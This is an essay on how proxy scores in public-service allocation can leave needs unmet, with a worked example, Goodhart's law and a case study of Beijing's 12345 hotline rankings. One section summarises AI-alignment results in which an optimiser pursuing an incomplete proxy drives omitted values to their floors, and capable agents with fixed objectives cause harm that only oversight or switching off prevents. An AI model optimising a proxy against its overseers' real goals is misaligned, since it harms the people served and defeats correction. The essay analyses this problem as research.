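# Proxy objectives in algorithmic allocation of public services, and whether they leave needs unmet

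## Need, proxies and how an allocation algorithm can fall short

Algorithmic allocation of public services is the use of a scoring rule or computer program to decide who receives help that a public body cannot give to everyone. Public bodies in many countries use it to allocate cash transfers, subsidised housing, home care, donated organs and municipal repairs. The methods range from a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand to statistical models fitted to millions of records. Because no office can observe need directly, all of these methods rank people by a proxy, which is a measurable quantity such as past spending, answers to a questionnaire, predicted survival or satisfaction with the service. When the proxy differs from need, a ranking can do well on the proxy and still reflect need badly.

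*Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews 75 papers that apply algorithms to healthcare, disaster relief, organ transplantation, homelessness and welfare. Some gave priority to the most vulnerable people, some to those who would benefit most, and others aimed to shorten waits, cut costs or, in hospitals, make doctors more satisfied. Only about a third discussed the ethics of the goal they had chosen.

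### From a mandate to a cut-off

A service's stated need is the one its mandate names, such as poverty or homelessness. Officials gather data on people who might have that need, and a model or points table turns each person's data into a score. The office then works down the ranking until the budget runs out, which is how *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) describes targeting under limited resources. The score of the last person served is the cut-off. An office can also skip the ranking and send canvassers to every household in a district.

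Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, describe an allocation system using three components: a population, in which each person has observable features x and an outcome y; a utility function u(y, a), which gives the value of helping (a = 1) or not helping (a = 0) a person with outcome y; and a capacity α, the share of the population that the programme can serve. The best rule π maximises the average of u(y, π(x)) while serving no more than α. Most research treats the three components as fixed and looks for the best π. But planners also choose the components, and even a perfect ranking cannot correct for a badly chosen u.

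An allocation algorithm can fall short well before it ranks anyone, because of the records it learns from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose human services department wanted to find the people in most need of housing help. The model learned from records of who had used homelessness services. People who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas leave no such record, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The damage in Allegheny County is probably modest, because most homeless people there use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, and the researchers chose a twelve-month window so that every record would include a winter. The same measure would miss more people in a warmer place.

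Recording need as data can also change what a government counts as need. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied SISFOH, the Peruvian system that classifies households by poverty to determine their eligibility for support. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, they argue that turning poverty into administrative data changes who counts as deserving. The system does not classify a family as poor if its hardship fits none of the recorded categories.

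Even with perfect data, an agency would have to choose between prioritising the people who are worst off and those who would benefit most from help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an American model that predicted how long unemployed people would stay on benefit. The model outperformed earlier ones in other states, but the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Ranking people by predicted duration therefore identifies those with poor prospects but gives the office little information about whom it can help. One could still defend the ranking on the ground that the worst-off have a moral claim to attention whether or not they respond best. That defence depends on what need means, which more accurate predictions cannot settle.

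### Four kinds of need

The argument over what "need" means predates allocation algorithms. In *A taxonomy of social need*, the British social-policy scholar Bradshaw (1972) observed that administrators and researchers used the word in four different senses, often without noticing.

Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that experts or officials lay down, such as a nutritional minimum. Felt need is what people say they want when somebody asks. Expressed need is felt need turned into action: an application, a call, a name on a waiting list. Comparative need belongs to a person who resembles those already receiving a service but does not receive it. (Reported need, in the vocabulary of allocation systems, covers what people say they need in an interview as well as what they apply for or complain about, so it straddles the second and third.)

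Bradshaw gives the example of a council that wants to know how many of its elderly residents need public housing. It can measure normative need by surveying overcrowding and missing amenities, felt need by asking the same respondents whether they would like to move, and expressed need by counting its waiting list. For comparative need, it looks for people outside council housing who resemble its tenants. The four totals will differ, and each measure has faults. The experts who define normative need disagree with one another and may impose middle-class standards on working-class people. People cannot feel a need for a service they have never heard of, and many are reluctant to admit that they have become less independent. Waiting lists include applicants who have since found a home and omit people disqualified by a residence rule. The comparative measure uses existing provision as its standard,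 although two districts may both have too little.

Bradshaw's scheme is useful for showing where measures of need disagree. It gives each person a plus or minus on each measure, in the order normative, felt, expressed, comparative. A woman in an overcrowded flat who wants to move and resembles existing tenants, but has never applied, is + + − +. A man who has applied, wants to move and resembles the tenants, but whose present home meets the council's standard, is − + + +. A council that works from its waiting list houses the man and never learns of the woman. Bradshaw suggested that it might reasonably put her first, but did not claim that it must, because to call someone "in need" is to judge that the person's condition conflicts with a society's values and ought to change. Surveys can establish the condition but cannot settle that judgement.

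Every proxy implies a position in this dispute, usually an unstated one. Complaint counts measure expressed need, while caller satisfaction, which Beijing uses to rank its officials, is closer to felt need. A vulnerability questionnaire reflects somebody's norm for what counts as need. A model trained on past recipients or past health spending extends comparative need, because it identifies people who resemble those who already received something. It will therefore tend to rate people as low-need if they missed out under the old system for reasons of access.

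### Six applicants and three places

Suppose six people apply to a service with three places. The amount of need a place would relieve for each applicant, scored on a common scale, is 10, 9, 8, 5, 4 and 2. The office cannot see these scores, but it can predict how much a place would raise each applicant's satisfaction. Its predictions, in the same order, are 3, 8, 2, 9, 7 and 1.

An office that knew every applicant's need would serve the first three and relieve 27 of the 38 units of need. An office that ranks by satisfaction picks the applicants with gains of 9, 8 and 7, whose needs are 5, 9 and 4, and relieves 18 units. A lottery for the three places relieves 19 units on average, since the mean need is 38/6, which is one more than ranking by satisfaction relieves.

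The proxy shortfall is the need met by the best possible ranking minus the need met by the proxy ranking, with the same budget. Here it is 27 − 18 = 9. The satisfaction ranking leaves 20 units of need unmet, but the other 11 would go unmet even under the best ranking because there are only three places. The applicants with needs of 10 and 8 miss out because of the proxy, while the applicant with a need of 2 misses out under either ranking because there are too few places.

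*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) uses the same subtraction to define the regret of an allocation as the best total benefit that a given number of awards could produce, minus the benefit that the allocation does produce. One of the paper's baselines is a lottery, which is easy to beat and needs no data. An agency whose score does worse than a lottery is paying to reduce the total benefit.

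The size of the shortfall depends on the budget as well as on the proxy.

| Places | Need met, ranking by need | Need met, ranking by satisfaction | Need met, lottery (average) | Proxy shortfall | Unmet for want of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 | 5 | 28 |
| 2 | 19 | 14 | 12.7 | 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 32 | 28 | 25.3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 36 | 36 | 31.7 | 0 | 2 |
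| 6 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

The satisfaction ranking does better than the lottery when there are two or four places, but worse when there are three. With five places it makes no mistakes, because the one person it leaves out needs the least. A score can therefore be judged good or bad only for a given cut-off.

### Why satisfaction drifts away from need

The satisfaction figures in the example are plausible, because the two columns can differ for ordinary reasons. The standard account of how citizens judge public services is the expectancy-disconfirmation model, in which satisfaction equals perceived performance minus expectation. If two tenants receive an identical roof repair that both would rate at 6 out of 10, the one who expected an 8 has a satisfaction score of −2 and the one who expected a 3 has a score of +3, regardless of how badly each roof leaked.

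The model has held up fairly well. *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004) surveyed New York City residents and found that expectations, and above all the gap between expectation and experience, are fundamental to satisfaction. *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction"*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, found support for a later experimental version of the model in Hong Kong in 2017 and in Shenzhen in 2021. But treating satisfaction as experience minus expectations is too simple. It implies that an office can please people by promising them less, whereas the New York results suggested that managers should encourage high expectations alongside good services. *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* (Favero, Walker and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 654 Hong Kong residents four times and found that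 the effect of expectations can be modest and short-lived, while current impressions of quality carry over into later satisfaction.

Jon Elster and Amartya Sen pointed out that hardship changes what people want. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach were never worth eating. People with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have without noticing the change, which Elster distinguished from deliberately deciding to want less. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen argued that a person who has been poor for decades learns to want little, so counting satisfied desires understates severe deprivation. He had earlier cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows reported far less illness than widowers did, and he did not take this to mean that the widows were healthier.

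This argument is open to the charge of paternalism that Bradshaw raised against normative need. If people's reports of their own wants are unreliable, somebody else must say what they need, and an official can then dismiss any preference they dislike as adapted.

Whether low expectations work against the poor depends on how an office uses satisfaction to allocate a service. People who expect little are easy to please, so an office that ranks people by predicted gain in satisfaction might well serve the most deprived first. An office that treats dissatisfaction as the sign of need would serve the same people last. Someone who has given up wanting a service will probably not apply for it, so neither office would score them.

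### Goodhart's law

In the six-applicant example, the proxy has a very weak positive correlation with need across the whole group (about 0.06), yet selecting on it does worse than chance. Such failures are usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

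*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several distinct failures that share that name. In allocation, it helps to distinguish selection from gaming. Selection can cause errors even when everyone acts in good faith, because the people with the highest scores include a disproportionate number whose scores are too high by mistake, and a strict cut-off increases their share of those selected. Gaming occurs when people respond to the measure, as when officials seek good ratings or applicants learn which answers earn points.

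*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the clearest mathematical account of selection. It uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is an error. If the error is independent of the goal and its variance is ε² times the goal's variance, the correlation between M and G is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). When an office keeps only the top fraction α of people ranked by M, the question is whether M is still correlated with G among the people it keeps.

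That depends on how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, the correlation inside the selected group fades extremely slowly, and the measure stays useful roughly until the selected fraction α falls below exp(−1/(2ε²)). When large errors are more common, as under a power law, the correlation can reach zero or turn negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further pressure on the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. For thick-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to select no fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would consider very good, an office can select roughly the top half and no fewer. A correlation of 0.99 permits selecting the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires 0.99995. Under normal errors, the formula for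 a correlation of 0.99 would allow a cut as fine as one person in fifty billion. The overall correlation, which is the figure an agency is most likely to publish, is therefore a poor guide to whether the cut-off is safe.

It is generous to assume that error is independent of need. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the measure exaggerates most where the goal is lowest, so maximising the measure minimises the goal. The six applicants show a milder form of the same link. Satisfaction minus need is −7, −1, −6, 4, 3 and −1, and the only positive errors belong to the applicants with needs of 5 and 4, who both get places. In a real service, the pattern to look for is a score that overstates the need of people who are managing fairly well.

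### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also leave out part of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about how bad the result can get. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and a robot, which stands for any optimiser, has a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The person always prefers more of any attribute, and more of any included attribute raises the proxy. All attributes draw on a common resource, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The robot maximises the proxy, and nobody revises the proxy along the way.

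If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further, so it would not have finished. The floor might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions for disaster. For any level of utility u, however low, optimisation drives the person's utility to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, usually because of diminishing returns.

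Pursuing a target that omits part of a service's value can raise the total value at first and then lower it. Suppose a housing office divides 100 staff hours between answering calls and making repairs, and the value of each activity is the square root of the hours it gets. The office's target counts only calls. It starts with 20 hours on calls and 80 on repairs, for a total value of 4.5 + 8.9 = 13.4. As the office moves hours from repairs to calls, the total rises to 14.1 at an even split, falls back to 13.4 at 80 hours on calls, and ends at 10 when calls take all 100. A manager who evaluated the target during the initial rise would have seen a real improvement and reported a success.

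The example also shows a limit of the theorem. Arbitrarily large harm requires something that can keep getting worse, but repair hours cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 10. Harm is even more limited when a single ranking fills a fixed number of places. With three places and six applicants, the worst possible ranking still relieves 11 units, so using a proxy could lose at most 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe other ways to avoid this problem. If the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, improving a suitable proxy also raises utility. If the person can watch and revise the objective at intervals, or switch the robot off, a proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most will raise utility for a while, provided that changes are slow enough to catch and the robot wastes nothing. If the robot is allowed to be wasteful, the only safe instruction in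 the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The familiar administrative counterparts are minimum standards for work that no target covers and regular review of the target.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a highly capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes does worse than a policy chosen with no information, while an agent of suitably limited capability does some good with the same objective. The uninformed policy plays much the same role as the lottery among the six applicants. The result depends on an agent that can discover extreme strategies. A formula for sorting a waiting list cannot do this, but officials whose careers depend on the formula have more scope to devise strategies of their own.

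### More places or a better score

In the table above, an office with four places and the faulty satisfaction ranking relieves 28 units, one more than an office with three places and a perfect ranking. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines when expanding capacity helps more than improving prediction. It measures success as the share of the worst-off people whom an office finds. Its prediction-access ratio is the improvement from a little more capacity divided by the improvement from a little more accuracy. A planner should expand capacity when the cost of that extra capacity, divided by the cost of the extra accuracy, is below this ratio.

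Suppose an office can screen a fifth of the population and wants to find the worst-off fifth, using a score that explains 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes. If outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, the formula implies that the office finds about 44 per cent of the people it seeks. Raising the explained share to 45 per cent increases this to about 54 per cent, while keeping the old score and screening two-fifths of the population increases it to about 69 per cent. Much of the second gain comes simply from screening more people (a lottery would go from 20 to 40 per cent), and doubling a programme is usually expensive. Still, the ratio of the gain from expanding screening to the gain from improving prediction stays at 1 or above whenever the score explains between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation and the office can screen no more people than it is looking for. Most existing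 systems explain about 20 per cent. Better prediction helps more when the score explains almost nothing, or when it is almost perfect and capacity matches the size of the group.

In their 2026 work on meta-design, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues replaced the bell curves with real data, simulating a cash-transfer programme with a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Such programmes estimate poverty from short questionnaires, which cost about 13 dollars a household (adjusted for purchasing power), against 100 dollars for the transfer. The best balance between capacity and data depended on the objective. When the objective was the number of poor households reached, a little more capacity did far more good than a little more data, but cost about eight times as much. For a typical programme, with questionnaires from 20 per cent of households and transfers for 5 per cent, the extra benefit roughly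 offset the extra cost, so the existing balance was about right.

Counting poor households treats everyone below the poverty line alike, so they then replaced that objective with a standard utility function in which an extra dollar matters more the poorer the recipient. With the setting they used, a 100-dollar transfer to a household that consumes 500 dollars a year counts about seven times as much as the same transfer to one that consumes 1,000. Because differences among the poor now mattered more, the advice reversed. It was now to spend much of the early budget on data and, in the programme with 20 per cent coverage, to move money from transfers to questionnaires. Both objectives favour the poor, and a ministry might adopt either without much debate.

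Using German labour-market records, they modelled an employment office trying to identify people at risk of being out of work for a year or more. Jobseekers' past dealings with the agency provided most of the useful information, and other kinds of data added little. Under the illustrative costs they used, the office should acquire the few informative records early, then spend on the capacity to serve more people.

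Sometimes an office can do without individual scores. Jacobsen and Kohli find that giving aid to whole areas or groups works better than giving it to selected individuals when budgets are small, data is expensive, average welfare is low, inequality between areas is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. However, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of eviction prevention in which outreach to selected individuals did substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood.

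All of these comparisons measure accuracy in predicting the outcome the planner cares about, so they may not hold for accuracy in predicting a proxy. The office with six applicants already predicts satisfaction perfectly, so spending money to predict it better would achieve nothing, while a fourth place would help however the applicants were ranked.

### When under-service counts as systematic

An algorithm can fall short of a perfect ranking without making things worse, because no agency had a perfect ranking before. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) describes what American social agencies mostly use instead. Officials choose by hand which attributes deserve priority, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and assign each category a rank. Waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding both work this way. These rules have drawbacks too,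 which few people study, and a predictive score with a visible shortfall may still improve on them. A fair evaluation compares a new score with the rule it replaces, and the score should at least do better than a lottery.

Systematic under-service is a stronger charge than shortfall. It means that the same kind of people lose again and again, and it requires evidence on four points:

1. Somebody has measured need by a method that does not depend on the proxy.
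2. The comparison holds the budget fixed, so that scarcity cannot explain the gap.
3. The people passed over share a trait that an observer could have named in advance, and at equal scores they have greater need than others.
4. The pattern recurs across rounds, places or years.

The example of the six applicants was built to meet the first two conditions, but so far it meets neither of the others. Two people with great need lost their places in one round, which could be bad luck. If both turned out to live alone and to expect little from the authorities, and the next month's ranking passed over more people like them, the charge would begin to be justified. In real services, the first condition is the hardest to meet, since an agency with a good independent measure of need would have had less reason to adopt a proxy. Without such a measure, there may still be serious neglect, but nobody can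 tell how much of it a better score would fix.

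## Beijing's 12345 hotline: officials ranked by callers' satisfaction

Beijing's 12345 hotline takes requests of almost any kind, from blocked drains and cold radiators to unpaid wages and refunds from online shops. Since January 2019 the city has also used it to judge officials. Staff contact callers to ask how the local government dealt with their request, and each month the city ranks more than 300 local governments by the answers, which serve as the proxy for performance. The system's English name is Swift Response to Public Complaints. *Understanding Beijing* (2025), from the city's Foreign Affairs Office, gives its official mandate as responding quickly to requests, handling them efficiently, reporting back and dealing with problems before anyone complains.

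Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, describe how the city handled complaints before it ranked officials by callers' satisfaction. In 2017 a resident called repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain, while the urban management bureau and the township each insisted the other was responsible. The next year a sinkhole on a main road in another district stayed open for nearly two months. Specialist bureaus and territorial offices had overlapping duties. Officials who took on a case when it was unclear whose job it was risked being held responsible for it, and one told the researchers that the best way "was to prove it wasn't your job".

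The Beijing municipal government's *Report on the Party-Led Swift Response Reform*, an official history up to late 2021, traces the reform to an effort to catch illegal gold miners in the rural district of Pinggu. From January 2017, a township there could "blow the whistle" on miners, and every enforcement agency concerned had to arrive within 30 minutes. The city's Communist Party committee extended the arrangement to 169 subdistricts and townships in 2018, and in 2019 it declared that residents' requests would now serve as the whistle. Beijing has about 22 million people. Subdistricts and townships are its lowest tier of government. There were 333 of them in 2020, and more recent sources give 343.

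### From a call to a score

People can call at any hour or send a request through an app, a website or WeChat. Operators answer simple questions themselves. For other requests, software picks out keywords and sends a work order to the office responsible. The average time from call to work order is 3.7 minutes, according to an opinion article by two Renmin University researchers for the state broadcaster CGTN. When the location and responsibility are clear, the order goes straight to the subdistrict without waiting for the district government above it.

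When several government bodies are responsible for a problem, one of them has to lead. In June 2019 a resident reported an unauthorised multi-storey building going up in a narrow alley. The software sent the case to the subdistrict, the urban management bureau and the planning bureau, and named the subdistrict as coordinator. A missed deadline would count against all three. The deadline is two hours, 24 hours, seven days or 15 days, depending on the type of request.

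After the deadline, the hotline centre contacts callers and asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the government has responded to their complaint, whether it has resolved the issue, and whether they are satisfied with its response (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023, *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness*). The percentages who answer yes are the response rate, the resolution rate and the satisfaction rate, which officials call the "three rates". A local government's monthly score is the average of the three. For example, a township with rates of 100, 83.2 and 80.5 per cent scores 87.9 (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"*).

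According to the city government's official history, the centre follows up with every caller and gives resolution and satisfaction more weight than response. In both academic papers, the centre follows up with only some callers and weights the three measures equally. The papers' data come from 2019 and 2020, so the rules may have changed by the time the city wrote its account.

The weights determine how far courtesy can make up for a lack of repairs. Under a plain average, each caller can give an office three yes answers. An office that calls back promptly, explains why it cannot repair the lift and wins the caller's sympathy gets two, the same number as an office that repairs the lift but treats the caller rudely. Zhang and colleagues note that an office without the authority or money to solve a problem can still score well. Giving resolution more weight would reduce this effect, but the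 resolution rate also depends on what callers report, and the score does not include inspectors' reports.

City leaders have changed the objective when their priorities changed. From February to April 2020, they scored districts and subdistricts only on requests about the pandemic and the reopening of businesses, so a subdistrict earned no credit for helping a resident with a leaking roof. From May, they counted all requests again, with extra weight on those about the pandemic.

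Officials have also had to decide which requests should count. In its account of the 2021 regulation on the hotline, the city concedes that earlier rules had not made clear which requests the system should accept and act on. It presents the regulation as both giving callers rights and placing limits on them. Scorers apply special rules to some work orders, such as those from housing estates that their management companies have abandoned.

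### What a low rank costs an official

At a meeting near the end of each month, Beijing's political leader personally announces the ten local governments with the highest scores (the honour list) and the ten with the lowest (the shame roll). The leaders of the bottom ten must explain their problems and plans in front of their peers. Wei and colleagues report that leaders on the shame roll are blamed, have fewer chances of promotion and are sometimes punished. The results also go into officials' regular appraisals, and the Party's discipline commission has an office that looks for neglected requests. A bureau chief told Li and colleagues that being on the shame roll was a "political failure", because citizens' contentment had become a measure of loyalty.

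Districts have added their own incentives. Huairou moved its monthly review meeting to the premises of whichever subdistrict or township came last. Tongzhou pays rewards to subdistricts and townships in the city's top 50, to communities with full marks, and to communities from which nobody has called. Rewarding communities for having no calls is risky, because residents may not call for different reasons: officials may fix everything early, residents may not know about the hotline, or somebody may have asked them not to call.

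Subdistricts that receive many calls can get money as well as blame. The city directly supervises those with many requests and weak administration. One of them, Guangwai, had old infrastructure and a backlog of inherited disputes. City and district departments took on 55 projects there, including removing a high-voltage pylon, adding lifts to old buildings and creating a park. Guangwai's resolution rate rose from 40.1 to 94.7 per cent. Much of its earlier shortfall therefore seems to have come from a lack of money and authority, which putting pressure on its staff could not have fixed.

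### Seven years of rising rates

The city publishes the hotline's results every year. The latest figures come from the *2025 Annual Data Analysis Report* (2026) by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Government Services and Data Management, and those for the year before come from the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). All the rates below are official, but the volumes for 2019 and 2023 are calculated from the following year's total and growth rate.

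| Year | Requests (millions) | Resolution rate (%) | Satisfaction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 7 | 53 (at the start) | 65 (at the start) |
| 2020 | over 11 | – | – |
| 2021 | – | 89 (by November) | 92 (by November) |
| 2023 | about 21.4 | – | – |
| 2024 | 24.2 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| 2025 | 25.8 | 97.3 | 97.7 |

Satisfaction is higher than resolution wherever the table gives both. If the same callers answered both questions, at least 12 in every 100 at the start of 2019 were satisfied although their problem remained unsolved. By 2025 that minimum had fallen to 0.4 in 100. The satisfaction rate therefore overstated the share of problems solved at first, but the two rates have since become almost indistinguishable in the official totals.

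Some of the published figures conflict. Li and colleagues give a resolution rate of 97 per cent for the end of 2022, but the city announced that the rate had risen to 96.7 per cent in 2024. The CGTN article applies the 2025 rates to all seven years of the hotline, although the city's figures for 2019 are far lower.

The citywide rates also reflect little of the subdistricts' work. In 2025 operators answered 64 per cent of requests themselves and sent out 9.39 million work orders. More than a quarter of all requests were about online platforms, including disputes over concert tickets, food delivery and online shopping. Many of these callers live elsewhere in China and call Beijing because the companies are registered there. Subdistricts and townships received only about 1.08 million work orders, or 16 per cent of those sent to the 16 districts.

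That is about 260 orders a month for the average subdistrict, few enough for luck to affect the ranking. If two subdistricts would each resolve 97 per cent of their cases in the long run, a monthly rate based on 260 answers would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the two could easily finish a point or two apart. When most offices score in the high nineties, a gap of that size could leave one of them with an embarrassing rank.

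### Faster handling and its side effects

Li and colleagues studied why officials stopped passing complaints to one another. They used process tracing, which reconstructs a chain of causes from several kinds of evidence. They conducted 42 interviews, observed meetings and call-centre work for more than 60 hours between 2018 and 2022, and read internal documents and monthly bulletins. In their account, Party leaders made complaints a political priority, the software made each office's record visible, and bureaus and subdistricts then had to cooperate because they shared scores. The average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to under five. The share of multi-agency complaints resolved jointly rose from 42 per cent in 2017 to 78 per cent in 2022.

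Their fieldwork shows how this works in practice. At a district meeting in 2021, the director of a subdistrict office put the live scoreboard on the screen and told a bureau chief that his missing inspection report was lowering the subdistrict's rates. Before the reform, subdistricts had little power over bureaus. Some offices also began to look for problems before residents called. One subdistrict official said his office now sent out teams in June to reduce calls about noise in July.

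This is good evidence about officials but weaker evidence about residents, because all 42 interviewees on the researchers' list were officials or hotline staff. The researchers worked as invited insiders, and the figures on speed and joint handling come from the city. Even when an office closes a complaint in five days, the problem may return in the sixth week.

Li and colleagues warn of "performative compliance", in which an office closes a file within seven days with a quick fix that leaves the cause alone. This is a familiar form of Goodhart's law, and the temptation is strongest when problems are slow and expensive to cure. The researchers also describe heavy strain on frontline staff, who can no longer put a trivial complaint aside to deal with a serious one. This makes serious needs harder to meet. If every work order counts the same, an office gets as much credit for resolving a complaint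 about a barking dog as for fixing a broken lift in a building full of elderly people, and the dog complaint is probably quicker to resolve.

In autumn 2022 callers flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care. Street-level offices had no power to end a lockdown or open a hospital ward, so their failure to meet those needs had little to do with how the city scored them.

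Chinese commentators have made related criticisms of hotlines across the country. Most published scorecards give heavy weight to answering calls, closing cases on time and satisfying callers, while few reward reducing the number of people who report the same problem. Some places check whether an office has dealt with each work order but never whether the problem has become rarer. Zhang Xiaojin, who heads a digital government institute at Tsinghua University, told Zheng (2026) that evaluation is starting to move from efficiency towards results. Beijing has moved in this direction since 2021 by choosing frequent problems each year for citywide action. One was delays in issuing property deeds, which the city says it had cleared for 168,000 homes by November 2021.

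### How officials respond to their rank

Wei and colleagues tested whether the public lists change performance. They had ten months of scores for the 333 local governments between March 2019 and April 2020, 3,300 observations in all. Their regression discontinuity design compares governments on either side of the cutoff between tenth and eleventh from the bottom. Governments close to the cutoff should be much alike, so a jump there in the next month's results probably comes from the list itself.

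In the month after being named on the shame roll, offices improved their scores by 4.4 points more and climbed about 27 more places than offices that narrowly avoided it. Offices on the honour list did 36 places worse the next month than those that just missed it, although the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. Both lists had better effects on performance in offices that depended more on money from higher levels of government.

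In the same regressions, for every point an office scored below its usual level, it gained back about three-quarters of a point the next month, whether or not it appeared on a list. A large part of any month's score is therefore temporary, and some offices have to explain themselves in front of the whole city more because they had a bad month than because they are badly run.

Zhang and colleagues studied the whole ranking over a longer period, from February 2019 to December 2020. An office at the very top tended to lose about 5 points the next month, and one at the very bottom tended to gain about 10. The change from losses to gains came at around 150th place. Much of this could be regression to the mean, since an office that has a lucky month will usually do worse in the next. When the researchers controlled for each office's distance from its own average, the effect of rank shrank but kept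 its direction. The effect was also slightly weaker in districts that supervise many offices, where each office has less to fear from a single superior.

Grassroots officials gave a plausible reason. They said offices move staff to the hotline after a poor ranking, and after a good one turn to work that helps careers more, such as attracting investment. If so, the attention a resident gets depends partly on how her subdistrict ranked last month, and two households with the same leak may wait different lengths of time.

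The two studies show that ranking officials changes their scores. Wei and colleagues caution that neither scores nor ranks directly measure a socially desirable outcome, and that astute officials may find ways to raise them in the short run. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, with Wenzhao Li of Renmin University an author of both studies and of the fieldwork described above. Replication by researchers elsewhere would help, especially with data on what happened to the complaints.

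### Checking the calls against the street

The city's street inspectors provide the closest thing to an independent check. Beijing divides its territory into grid squares, and an inspector walks each one and records problems such as rubbish, damaged facilities and illegal parking. *Performance Analysis of Smart City Governance* (2022) compares 220,000 hotline cases from July to September 2019 with more than two million that inspectors recorded in the same months.

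The analysis uses vector autoregression, a method that predicts each day's count from the counts of previous days. After a rise in hotline cases, inspectors' cases also rose at first, then fell below their expected level from about the third day to the fifth. The paper concludes that the hotline curbed urban problems after a short delay. It found no such effect for construction management or market regulation.

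This result gives the reform modest support, since an office that clears a street after a complaint should leave less for inspectors to find a few days later. But the data cover only three months, and the city uses inspectors' records to direct their daily work, so a fall in their cases could reflect where they were looking. Some of the authors work at a municipal research institute. The comparison also leaves out the three rates. A direct test would be to send inspectors to a random sample of addresses where callers had said the problem was solved, and to others where they had said it was not. The city could then calculate how often a problem remains after a caller has said it was solved.

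### How a caller's words change the priority

Before any official can respond, an operator decides how urgent the call is. Researchers working with the housing bureau of a Chinese city they call J City studied this decision in 254,257 transcribed complaints from 2019. Operators sent about a fifth of the cases to the relevant department at once and left the rest in the regular queue.

The researchers looked for three ways callers press their case. Some mention that they or the people affected are vulnerable, some threaten to take the matter to higher authorities, and a few threaten to harm themselves. Two coders labelled 5,000 complaints by hand, and the researchers trained a machine-learning model on these to label the rest. They then estimated how each kind of statement changed a complaint's chance of getting priority, allowing for its topic, urgency and emotional tone, among other things.

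| What the caller said | Share of complaints (%) | Change in the chance of priority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned vulnerability | 1.5 | +7.2 |
| Threatened to petition higher authorities | 1.2 | +66.3 |
| Threatened self-harm | 0.2 | +77.7 |

The figure for self-harm is easy to defend because somebody who may be about to die needs help immediately, and the hotline's rules can oblige operators to treat the call as urgent. The gap between the other two figures is more troubling. Threatening to petition higher authorities gains a caller about nine times as much as saying that a disabled child lives in the flat, which helps only a little. Callers who threatened to petition gained nothing more by also mentioning vulnerability.

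Part of the gap may reflect need, since people may threaten to petition when their problem is worse than the transcript shows or when other offices have already failed them. The researchers controlled for repeated complaints, though, and found that operators were less likely to give those priority. Someone who calls repeatedly but stays calm is therefore at a disadvantage. About 97 per cent of callers use none of the three appeals, so the appeals affect only a small part of the queue. But knowing which words work is a skill, and nothing suggests that the people in greatest need have more of it. The study covers one bureau's cases in another city, and Beijing's operators may behave differently.

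### Who never calls

All the evidence so far concerns people who called the hotline. In Bradshaw's terms, a hotline records expressed need, and a satisfaction survey of callers leaves out everyone else. The inspectors' records suggest how much a hotline can miss. Even if each of the 220,000 calls in the summer of 2019 had matched a separate problem found by inspectors, callers would have reported only about one in nine of the problems that inspectors found. Many of the others were no doubt minor. To judge whether the underreporting is unfair, a city has to know whether residents of some neighbourhoods don't report problems that residents elsewhere do.

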